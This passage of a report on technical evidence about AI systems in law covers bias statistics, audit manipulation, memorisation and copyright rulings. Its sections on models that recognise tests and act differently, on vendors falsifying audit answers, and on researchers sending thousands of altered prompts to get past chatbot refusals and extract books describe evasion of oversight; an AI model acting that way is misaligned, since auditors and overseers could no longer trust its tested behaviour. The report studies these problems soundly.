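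In an evaluation, the Commission or independent experts it appoints test the model themselves. Evaluators can use a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, to put thousands of prompts to a model without having a copy of it. This is enough to measure how often the model gives dangerous answers, but to decide between its two explanations, Anthropic also needed the transcripts and the ability to edit and replay them. The Act's reference to "technical means and tools" could cover this kind of access, and perhaps access to the weights, which the Act does not mention by name. The Act leaves the details of evaluations to the Commission's implementing rules.

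For high-risk systems, the Act gives authorities access to evidence in almost the reverse order of US litigation. American claimants have fought for years over training data, while an authority under the Act can get the datasets without trying anything else first. Source code comes last, which is sensible for a machine learning model but less so for a program with hand-written rules, such as FST, the New York DNA program. An authority that had to finish testing FST before reading its code might have decided the tests were enough and missed the undisclosed rule.

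Authorities can also use the EU's general product safety rules, which let them enter business premises, inspect without notice (US claimants have no comparable right) and obtain samples under a cover identity. An inspector could, for example, buy access to a hiring tool as an ordinary customer and check whether it matches the vendor's demonstration.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027.

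The postponement also affects what evidence is available. Under the Act, a high-risk system must log its operation automatically, and its provider and deployer must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Until those duties apply, a rejected applicant in Europe may find that the system recorded nothing. Even once they apply, someone who learns a year later that software scored her could be too late to get the logs, unless she or a regulator had asked the company to keep them.

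### Filling gaps in credit and hiring data

A regulator investigating discrimination often finds that the company never recorded the relevant characteristic. US rules, for example, generally forbid lenders to ask about race when someone applies for consumer credit other than a mortgage. The regulator can collect every application, which gives it a great advantage over a claimant with a few hundred declarations, but it must then estimate the applicants' race.

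The usual method combines each applicant's surname with the neighbourhood where she lives. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, published a version in 2014. For race r, surname s and neighbourhood g, the formula is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′).

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the group that lives in that neighbourhood. The sum on the right adds up the same product for every group.

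Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and that her neighbourhood is home to 0.01% of the country's Black population and 0.04% of its white population. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 0.01% = 0.006% for Black and 0.4 × 0.04% = 0.016% for white, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.016), or 27%. The regulator counts her as 27% of a Black applicant and 73% of a white one when it compares approval rates.

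Estimates of race that rely on applicants' neighbourhoods are poor evidence about any one person but can be useful across 100,000 applications. Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods may have higher incomes than other Black applicants, and the method will count many of them as white, so the comparison may misstate the gap in approval rates. A lender can fairly object to a finding that depends on a difference of one or two percentage points, but has little basis for objecting to one that depends on a difference of 20 points.

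New York City instead requires companies to produce the evidence themselves. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. If Workday's skills-matching feature had gone through such an audit, privilege would not have kept the summary from the public.

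The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so an audit would not have helped the applicants with age claims against Workday. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though the figure may later help someone who sues under discrimination law.

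The city's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on the others' results. Sharing data makes audits cheaper, but a combined figure can hide a serious effect at a single employer.

The law also applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules define this narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that considers its tool advisory can decide that the tool needs no audit and publish nothing. To check that decision, the city would need the same evidence a court would use to test this defence, such as how often recruiters overrule the tool.

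## Measuring a system's behaviour from outside

An auditor does not need to see a tool's code, weights or training data to calculate the impact ratios that New York requires. Black-box testing examines a system only through its inputs and outputs, and it is often all that a claimant can afford or a court will allow. An examiner can compare outcomes for different groups of real people, send the system pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, or count how often something occurs in a sample of its logs. Each method depends on different assumptions.

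| Method | What it measures | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on real outcomes | The gap between groups after both the tool and the staff have acted | The records cover everyone who applied, and the groups are alike in other ways that affect the result |
| Controlled queries | How much one attribute changes the tool's output | The version and settings match the disputed ones, and the paired inputs differ in nothing else |
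| Log sampling | How often something happened in real use | The examiner chose the logs at random, and the search recognises what it is looking for |

### A gap in hiring

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants over 40 and 1,000 younger ones, and advances 200 of the older group and 300 of the younger group to an interview. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67.

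That ratio is below the four-fifths guideline's threshold of 0.8. US agencies adopted this rule of thumb in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, to identify gaps that deserve a closer look. The guidelines don't cover age discrimination, but an expert in an age case can use the same calculation.

The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to repeal its interpretive rules on the subject in November, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers would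 still be liable for disparate impact, because that liability does not come from the guidelines.

The impact ratio ignores the number of applicants. If 2 of 10 older applicants and 3 of 10 younger ones advance, the ratio is also 0.67, but one more older applicant would close the gap. A significance test takes the numbers into account by comparing the gap with the typical size of a chance difference:

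z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the rate for both groups combined, 25%. The denominator is 0.0194, so z is 0.10 ÷ 0.0194, or about 5.2. For the groups of ten, z is only about 0.5. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three on this scale makes chance a doubtful explanation.

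If age made no difference, a gap this large would appear about once in four million tries. Lawyers and witnesses easily mistake this for a one in four million chance that the tool is fair. In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 50,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 29% and 30% give a z of about 3.5, even though the impact ratio is 0.97 and few people would call the gap serious. An expert should therefore report both the z and the impact ratio.

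Neither figure shows that the software caused the gap. The employer might be filling two jobs, with 40% of applicants advancing for one and 10% for the other, whatever their age. If two thirds of the younger applicants wanted the first job and two thirds of the older ones wanted the second, 30% of the younger group and 20% of the older group would advance. These rates match the example, but nobody would have treated older applicants worse. An expert can check for this by comparing younger and older applicants for the same job. Recruiters could also have caused the gap by passing over older people whom the tool had marked as strong.

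Employers that had the tool switched off, as many of Workday's customers apparently did, can help separate these explanations. Suppose 27% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones advanced at those employers. The tool can't have caused that 3-point gap. If the two sets of employers are otherwise similar, the tool accounts for about 7 of the 10 points at the employers that used it. This estimate is less certain than the original gap because it combines four selection rates, each with its own random error. With 1,000 applicants in each group, z falls to about 2.5.

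The larger worry is that employers choose whether to switch the tool on, and those that do may already have preferred younger staff. Comparing each employer before and after it switched the tool on removes many of these differences between employers. The evidence is strongest when several employers made the change in different months, because a shift in the job market would affect them all at once, whereas an effect of the tool should appear at each employer when it made the change.

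### Changing one attribute at a time

An examiner who can query the tool can send it two applications that are identical except for one attribute and see whether the results differ, without waiting for employers to change their settings. Economists developed this method to test human employers, sending them matched résumés under different names.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models with matched pairs of job applicants. They took about 6,000 real job adverts and wrote four pairs for each, for a total of 24,024. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

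GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, chose applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. In most pairs both applicants got the same answer, which doesn't contribute to the gap, so the researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different answers. If race made no difference, about 698 of these 1,396 pairs should have favoured each name. Instead, 953 favoured the white name and 443 the Black one, which is more than 13 standard deviations from an even split.

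None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two more seemed to until the researchers corrected for the number of models they had tested. That correction is needed because 14 tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 51% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if no model is biased.

OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and showed no measurable gap in 2026. An expert who tested the current model to find out how applicants fared in 2023 could therefore get the wrong answer, even about which group was favoured.

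The wording of the test matters too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Switching between telling the model to rate applicants and telling it to rank them affected the results about as much as the demographic differences did. An expert testing a vendor's product should therefore use the product itself, with the employer's settings and applications in their usual form, rather than a general chatbot with a prompt the expert wrote.

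Swapping names also cannot rule out disparate impact. A tool might ignore names but mark down anyone with a five-year gap in employment, which could disadvantage women more than men. Both applicants in a pair would have the same gap, so they would get the same score. The examiner would have to vary the gap, then use real applications to see which groups the penalty affects.

Age is harder to vary than a name. If the examiner makes an applicant 20 years older but leaves the work history unchanged, the application has 20 unexplained years. If she fills them with work, the older applicant has more experience. Neither method isolates age perfectly, so she should probably use both and report how much the results differ.

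### Counting events in logs

Experts can use controlled queries to test what a system can do, and logs to measure how often it has done so in actual use. In a copyright case, for example, an expert might search a random sample of 20 million conversations, drawn from 10 billion, for copied articles.

Finding no copies in a sample of conversations would not show that there were none overall. If the true rate is p, the chance that a sample of n conversations contains no copies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. This gives the 3 ÷ n rule for Anthropic's transcripts. With a sample of 20 million conversations, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3 ÷ 20,000,000, or 0.000015%. At that limit, 10 billion conversations could still contain about 1,500 copies.

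A figure of 1,500 could matter a great deal to a publisher seeking damages for each copied article, but it would be weak evidence that people use the chatbot instead of subscribing to a newspaper.

If the search does find copies, the expert can scale up the count to estimate the total. Forty hits would give an estimate of 20,000 copies, with a 95% range of roughly 14,000 to 27,000. The expert must also account for copies the search misses. If it detects only half of them, perhaps because the chatbot paraphrased slightly, the upper limit in the example with no hits doubles to 3,000. The expert can measure the detection rate by planting known copies among the logs.

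This arithmetic depends on random selection. If users had deleted 100 million of the conversations before the expert drew the sample, the 1,500 limit would apply only to the rest. The deleted conversations could contain any number of copies, and sampling more of the surviving logs would not show how many. This is why the disputes over what OpenAI deleted, replaced and filtered were so important. A sample can also be less informative than its size suggests if its conversations come from a few heavy users, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

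An expert may have a good reason to sample some logs more heavily than others. If 100 million of the conversations are about the news, and copying is likely there, she could draw all 20 million from that group. If she found no copies, that would mean the group contained fewer than 15. She would have to describe this as a result about news conversations only, and sample the others separately if they matter to the claim.

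### The dispute over COMPAS

Even when both sides accept the data, they can disagree about which statistic measures fairness. COMPAS, the reoffending-risk tool from *State v. Loomis*, is the best-known example. In May 2016, ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

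Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend. These percentages are the tool's predictive values for the two groups.

Both sets of figures were right. Later in 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that an imperfect tool cannot generally satisfy both ideas of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates. Chouldechova's version follows from the definitions:

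false positive rate = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × ((1 − v) ÷ v) × c

Here b is the share of the group that reoffends (the base rate), v is the predictive value, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

A hypothetical tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it flags 60% of those who reoffend and has a predictive value of 60%, meaning that 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them, so a predictive value of 60% means it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, or 17%. The tool works equally well for both groups by Northpointe's measure, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to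 be flagged if they are in the first group. To equalise these rates, the tool's designer would have to change the predictive value or miss more reoffenders in one group.

More data can't settle this disagreement, so the choice of measure must depend on the legal question. A defendant who says the tool wrongly labels people like him as dangerous needs the false positive rate. A judge deciding how much to rely on a high score needs the predictive value, which also suits a claim like Eric Loomis's that a court sentenced him on inaccurate information. In a disparate impact claim over hiring, the court compares selection rates first, and predictive value matters when the employer defends the tool as a good guide to performance. Experts should name their measure before they see the results, or each side will be tempted to choose the one that favours it.

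Both measures also used new criminal charges as the record of who had reoffended. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the data overstates the difference in base rates, and no calculation from that data can show by how much.

### Selective and unrepeatable results

Examples of a system's output can prove that it can do something without showing how often it does. The New York Times gave OpenAI's models parts of its articles and recorded the passages they reproduced, as Cen and colleagues mention. OpenAI objected in 2024 that this had taken tens of thousands of attempts. If so, the examples still show that the models could reproduce the text, which is relevant to whether they had stored it. But they show little about what happens in ordinary use, because people rarely paste in the opening of an article to get the rest. To estimate a rate,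 an expert needs every attempt, including the failures, and prompts like those people really use.

Random variation can be mistaken for bias. Before comparing groups, an examiner should send the same input several times to see how much the answers change, and should also swap names within a group. In the test by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers within 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, yet its overall gap was only 3 points because most of the differences cancelled out. Comparing two white names would show how many of these differences are related to race. An applicant might lose an interview because of her name even if the tool treats the groups equally on average.

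### Systems altered for an audit

A company that knows its system is being tested can change how the system behaves. Volkswagen did this with cars that recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. According to the report, Meta found out which search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scam adverts, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scam adverts than they would have otherwise.

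Very few false answers can change a result. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a company needs to change only two answers to hide a gap of one percentage point in an audit of 400 cases split equally between two groups. In the hiring example, a vendor could raise the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.8 by advancing 40 more older applicants, which would change 2% of the 2,000 answers.

An auditor can guard against this with canaries, which are cases whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she ran them earlier through an ordinary customer's account. If the vendor changes m of n answers and cannot tell which cases are canaries, the chance that k canaries expose it is

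1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

With 20 canaries among the 2,000 applicants, the chance of catching at least one change is 33%. The auditor can raise this chance by choosing canaries whose answers the vendor would want to change. If all 20 are older applicants whom the tool normally rejects, the 40 changes fall among only 800 people, and the chance rises to 64%.

Godinot and colleagues propose a further safeguard. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases, and the company runs them all and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a smaller sample of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which ones she looked at. A company that wants to be confident of passing has to falsify answers across the whole set, which gives the auditor more chances to catch it with the canaries.

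In tests on credit, sentencing and hate speech data, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection without a larger audit sample. It helped little with the hate speech data, where the smaller group was only 8% of the cases and a few changes were enough to pass. The estimates are somewhat generous because they are based on the number of changes that would make a pass very likely, and a company willing to take a risk could make fewer.

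Letting the company choose the sample is riskier still. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) found that a selected sample can look both fair and representative when the full data is neither. If a court has preserved the logs, the examiner can do a simpler check by rerunning old applications and comparing the new answers with those that real applicants received. For a tool that always gives the same score to the same application, any mismatch needs an explanation.

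### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in a test even if its developer has done nothing to make it do so. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to judge which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

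Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. Developers often look for signs that a model has noticed a test unprompted by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute that make this method look unreliable. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

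The evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 paper, describes experiments that adjusted models' internal activity to raise or lower this awareness. When the researchers lowered it in the model Qwen3, the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from 20.1% to 41.8%. This result should worry a court because an ordinary test would have understated the danger. But the same change lowered the rate in another model, QwQ, from 36.2% to 28.8%. Models may also take more risks when they treat a situation as unreal, as Anthropic's did in the cybersecurity incidents.

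Other results suggest that recognising a test has little effect on a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite later work on eight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested barely changed the answers. Anthropic says that its Claude Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. An expert cannot assume that the effect is small for the model in dispute, or assume that it has a particular direction.

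More realistic tests should help. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5 to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test. It added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to a standard set of multiple-choice questions, but to none in a set of tasks that involved using software tools to cause harm. It also added the symbol in about 15% of real conversations, so the symbol is an imperfect guide. Still, the difference suggests exam-style questions are especially easy to recognise as tests. The researchers also tried to detect test awareness from the model's internal activity, but no method worked reliably.

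According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the AI Security Institute checks how realistic its tests are by comparing them with records of its own staff using Claude for real programming work. The institute warns that some tasks will make a model suspect a test however realistic the setting, because nobody yet gives models such dangerous work in practice. Realistic tests are easier to build for most legal disputes, which usually concern something a system has already done many times, so an expert can take prompts from real logs. The expert can also compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in those logs, which were recorded before anyone was testing it. A large difference would be a reason to trust the logs over the test.

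### What another expert needs to repeat the test

A test is much more useful as evidence if the other side's expert can rerun it. The record should include:

- the version tested and its hash, the date, the settings, any system prompt and filters, and whether the queries went through a public service, a customer's account or a connection that the company set up for the audit
- every input in full and how the expert chose it, including, for a random sample, the list she drew from and the seed, a starting number that lets software repeat the same draw
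- every output, including errors, refusals and attempts that the expert left out of the results
- the rules and code for scoring the outputs, the measure she chose in advance, the number of comparisons she made and anything she changed after seeing the data

Gao and colleagues provide much of this. They print their prompt, give the randomness setting, and explain that they excluded any answer without a "yes" or "no". But they reached the models through outside services, so nobody can repeat the work once those services drop the older versions. In a lawsuit, the frozen copy avoids this problem.

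If the system's answers vary at random, a second expert will not get exactly the same numbers, and the record should state how much difference to expect. Suppose the first expert sends a prompt 5,000 times and finds 100 defamatory replies. If nothing has changed, a second run of 5,000 should usually produce between 73 and 127. A count of 115 would support the original result, while a count of 200 would suggest the two experts had tested different systems or had counted different things as defamatory.

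## Finding out what a model contains and how it works inside

Testing a model from outside shows what it does, but a court may also need to know whether the model's weights contain a copy of someone's book, or why the model rejected an applicant. Judges have already ruled on whether weights contain copies, which depends on memorisation, a model's capacity to reproduce passages of its training data.

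### Measuring memorisation

The chance that a language model will reproduce a whole passage after a given prompt, called the extraction probability, is the product of the probabilities it gives to the passage's tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the passage's first token after the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second token after the prompt and the first token, and so on. If every token in a 50-token passage (about 38 English words) has a probability of 0.98, the model will reproduce the passage in about 36% of attempts. At 0.9 the figure is about 0.5%, and at 0.2 it is about 1 in 10³⁵. An extraction probability of even 1% for a distinctive passage is therefore very hard to explain unless the model has memorised it.

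An examiner who has the weights can run the passage through the model once, read off each token's probability and multiply the probabilities together. Commercial services rarely reveal all of these probabilities, so an outsider usually has to send prompts and examine the responses.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights for memorised passages from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 that circulated on file-sharing networks. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

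Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised about 0.6% of passages from Books3 on average, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average over a whole dataset is therefore poor evidence about one claimant's book. The table covers three models trained on Books3 and gives the share of two books that each model would reproduce, in 50-token pieces, with at least the stated probability. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is the first named claimant in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

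| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
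| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Reproducing pieces of a book is easier than reproducing all of it. If a model had a 50% chance of reproducing each 50-token piece, it would get ten in a row right about once in a thousand attempts. But the researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out almost the entire 304-page *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. They used a method that searches for the most probable continuation instead of picking tokens at random, and they supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped. The result scored 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case.

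The length of the prompt has a large effect on how much of a book the method finds. When prompted with passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it found about 12.5% of the book in Llama 3.1 70B using 50 tokens and nearly 80% using 800. An expert who wants a low figure can use short prompts, so the parties should agree on the length beforehand or report results for several lengths.

### Books from commercial models

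Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, ran a similar test on four commercial models in August and September 2025, without access to the weights. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Their score was the share of the whole book that the model reproduced in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

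The researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, both of which complied with the request. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first. The researchers got past the safeguards by sending 258 altered versions of the request to Claude and 5,179 to GPT-4.1. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.

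These figures show what was possible but don't rank the four companies. The researchers mostly chose books they already knew Llama had memorised, used different settings for each model and generally reported the run that recovered the most. Even so, most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

The number of attempts could matter to liability as well as to science. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger when a simple request produces the text. Someone who sends thousands of prompts to defeat the safeguards bears some of the responsibility for the copy. Experts therefore have another reason to record every attempt and refusal.

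### The tests in *Kadrey v. Meta*

The US District Court for the Northern District of California had much weaker evidence of memorisation in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued over Meta's use of their books to train Llama. Meta had given its models further training to stop them from repeating such text. Its expert tried to make them repeat it anyway, but no model produced more than 50 tokens from the authors' books. The plaintiffs' expert tested the Llama model most prone to repetition, which produced 50 tokens in 60% of her tests. She testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

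Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate enough of the books "to matter". He held that the training was fair use and granted Meta summary judgment on the claim that it infringed copyright. He also wrote that the authors had made the wrong arguments and had offered no evidence for a more promising one, which was that a flood of AI-written books would shrink the market for theirs.

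Cooper and colleagues' findings make the authors' evidence look thin. With longer prompts, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the thirteen authors in the case. This doesn't strictly contradict the experts, because the study also measured pieces of 50 tokens. The study tested only models that continue a text, not ones adapted for chat, so it may have used versions without Meta's extra training. But it suggests that a model can have memorized most of a book even if it reproduces no more than 50 tokens of it per answer.

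The difference would not necessarily have changed the ruling. The judge was mainly concerned with substitutes, and someone who needs half the book to get the other half will not use Llama instead of buying it. The difference would matter much more to a claim that the weights themselves are a copy. The court noted that its ruling bound only these thirteen authors. Cooper and colleagues think that large class actions are a poor fit for memorisation claims, because memorisation varies from book to book, even for the same author.

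A lawyer questioning the researchers would probably point out that the decision lists one of them, Mark Lemley, among Meta's lawyers. Their results do not consistently favour either side, and some are awkward for Meta.

### London and Munich on whether weights hold a copy

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about model weights within a week of each other. *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), heard in the High Court of Justice in London, concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator. There was evidence that its developers had trained it on Getty's photographs, though probably in the United States. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK.

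Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. She described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training. The claim failed because an infringing copy had to be a copy of a work, and the model was not one.

That finding rests on what the parties agreed. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* says both sides accepted that the weights do not store visual information from the training data. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* explains that Getty did not argue that the model is or contains a copy, and relied instead on a reading of the statute that didn't require this.

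The agreed fact may be too broad for Stable Diffusion in general. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues reported recovering near-copies of 109 training images from an early version, after testing 350,000 of the images that appeared most often in its data. That result, about one image in 3,200, doesn't show that the model held any of Getty's photographs, but a claimant who wanted to contest the point could have run a similar test on its own pictures.

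GEMA, which collects licence fees for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the regional court, LG München I, held that a judge can establish memorisation by comparing the original with what the model produces in response to a simple prompt. PwC's *LG München* reports that the judges ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. The lyrics were fixed in the weights in a form that a user could make perceptible, which was enough for a reproduction under German law, even though the weights held them only as probabilities.

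The extraction calculations support the Munich court's conclusion that the chatbot did not reproduce the lyrics by chance. Web search is another possible explanation, because a chatbot that looks up lyrics online can recite them without having memorised them. An expert repeating the test should switch off web search or, better, query the frozen model directly.

The London and Munich courts weighed different facts. In the London case, the parties agreed that the weights stored no images, while the Munich judges had outputs that matched the lyrics. The models and the statutes also differed. But the courts still disagree on the legal question of when patterns learned in training amount to a copy.

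The Munich court took the argument further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court heard academic research on extraction and compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still count as copies. The comparison is good only up to a point, because a JPEG file yields the same picture every time, whereas a model may yield a lyric in 90% of attempts or in one attempt out of 10,000. The lower the extraction probability, the harder it is to say that the model holds the work in a form anyone could perceive.

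None of this is settled. The online case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists that case as pending at the higher regional court. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty taking its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. That court may leave the agreed technical facts untouched if it decides only whether the statute requires a copy. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. That opinion concerns outputs, so it may not resolve the dispute over weights.

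### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A claimant may need to show only that the developer trained on her work. Long, nearly exact output is good evidence of this, because a model can memorise only text it was trained on. A lack of such output does not show that the developer left the work out. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained it on the book.

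Researchers have therefore tried to use subtler signs to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text, which is called membership inference. The simplest version measures how predictable the text is to the model, on the theory that text it was trained on is more predictable. But a press release full of stock phrases is also predictable, even if the model was never trained on it.

A subtler error comes from the choice of comparison texts. Suppose an expert compares an author's older novels with books published after the model's training ended, and finds that the model predicts the older ones better. The model may have trained on those novels, or the newer books may just contain names, events and slang that were rarer in its training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr told training texts from other texts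 in common test datasets more accurately than published methods did, without using the model at all. The published methods' apparent success could therefore have come from differences between the two groups of texts.

Cooper and colleagues used two controls to check that their much stricter method did not have this fault. They applied it to Phi 4, a model that Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. In Coates's book, the method found only widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. They also tested Llama on four books published after its training. In one of these, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion, far below their threshold of 1 in 1,000.

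As the quotations in Phi 4 show, extraction can establish that a model learned a passage, but not which copy it learned from. If a famous paragraph appears on 500 websites, reproducing it does not prove that the developer downloaded the book it comes from. To prove that, the claimant needs longer or more obscure passages, or the developer's own records.

A publisher can prepare better evidence in advance. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend random markers in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). The publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to place on its website and keeps the other 999 private. Because the choice was random, if the model never trained on the page, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the published string will be the most predictable to the model. The method cannot help with books already published,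 and a developer that filters out odd strings may remove the marker but keep the article.

### Finding a model's reasons

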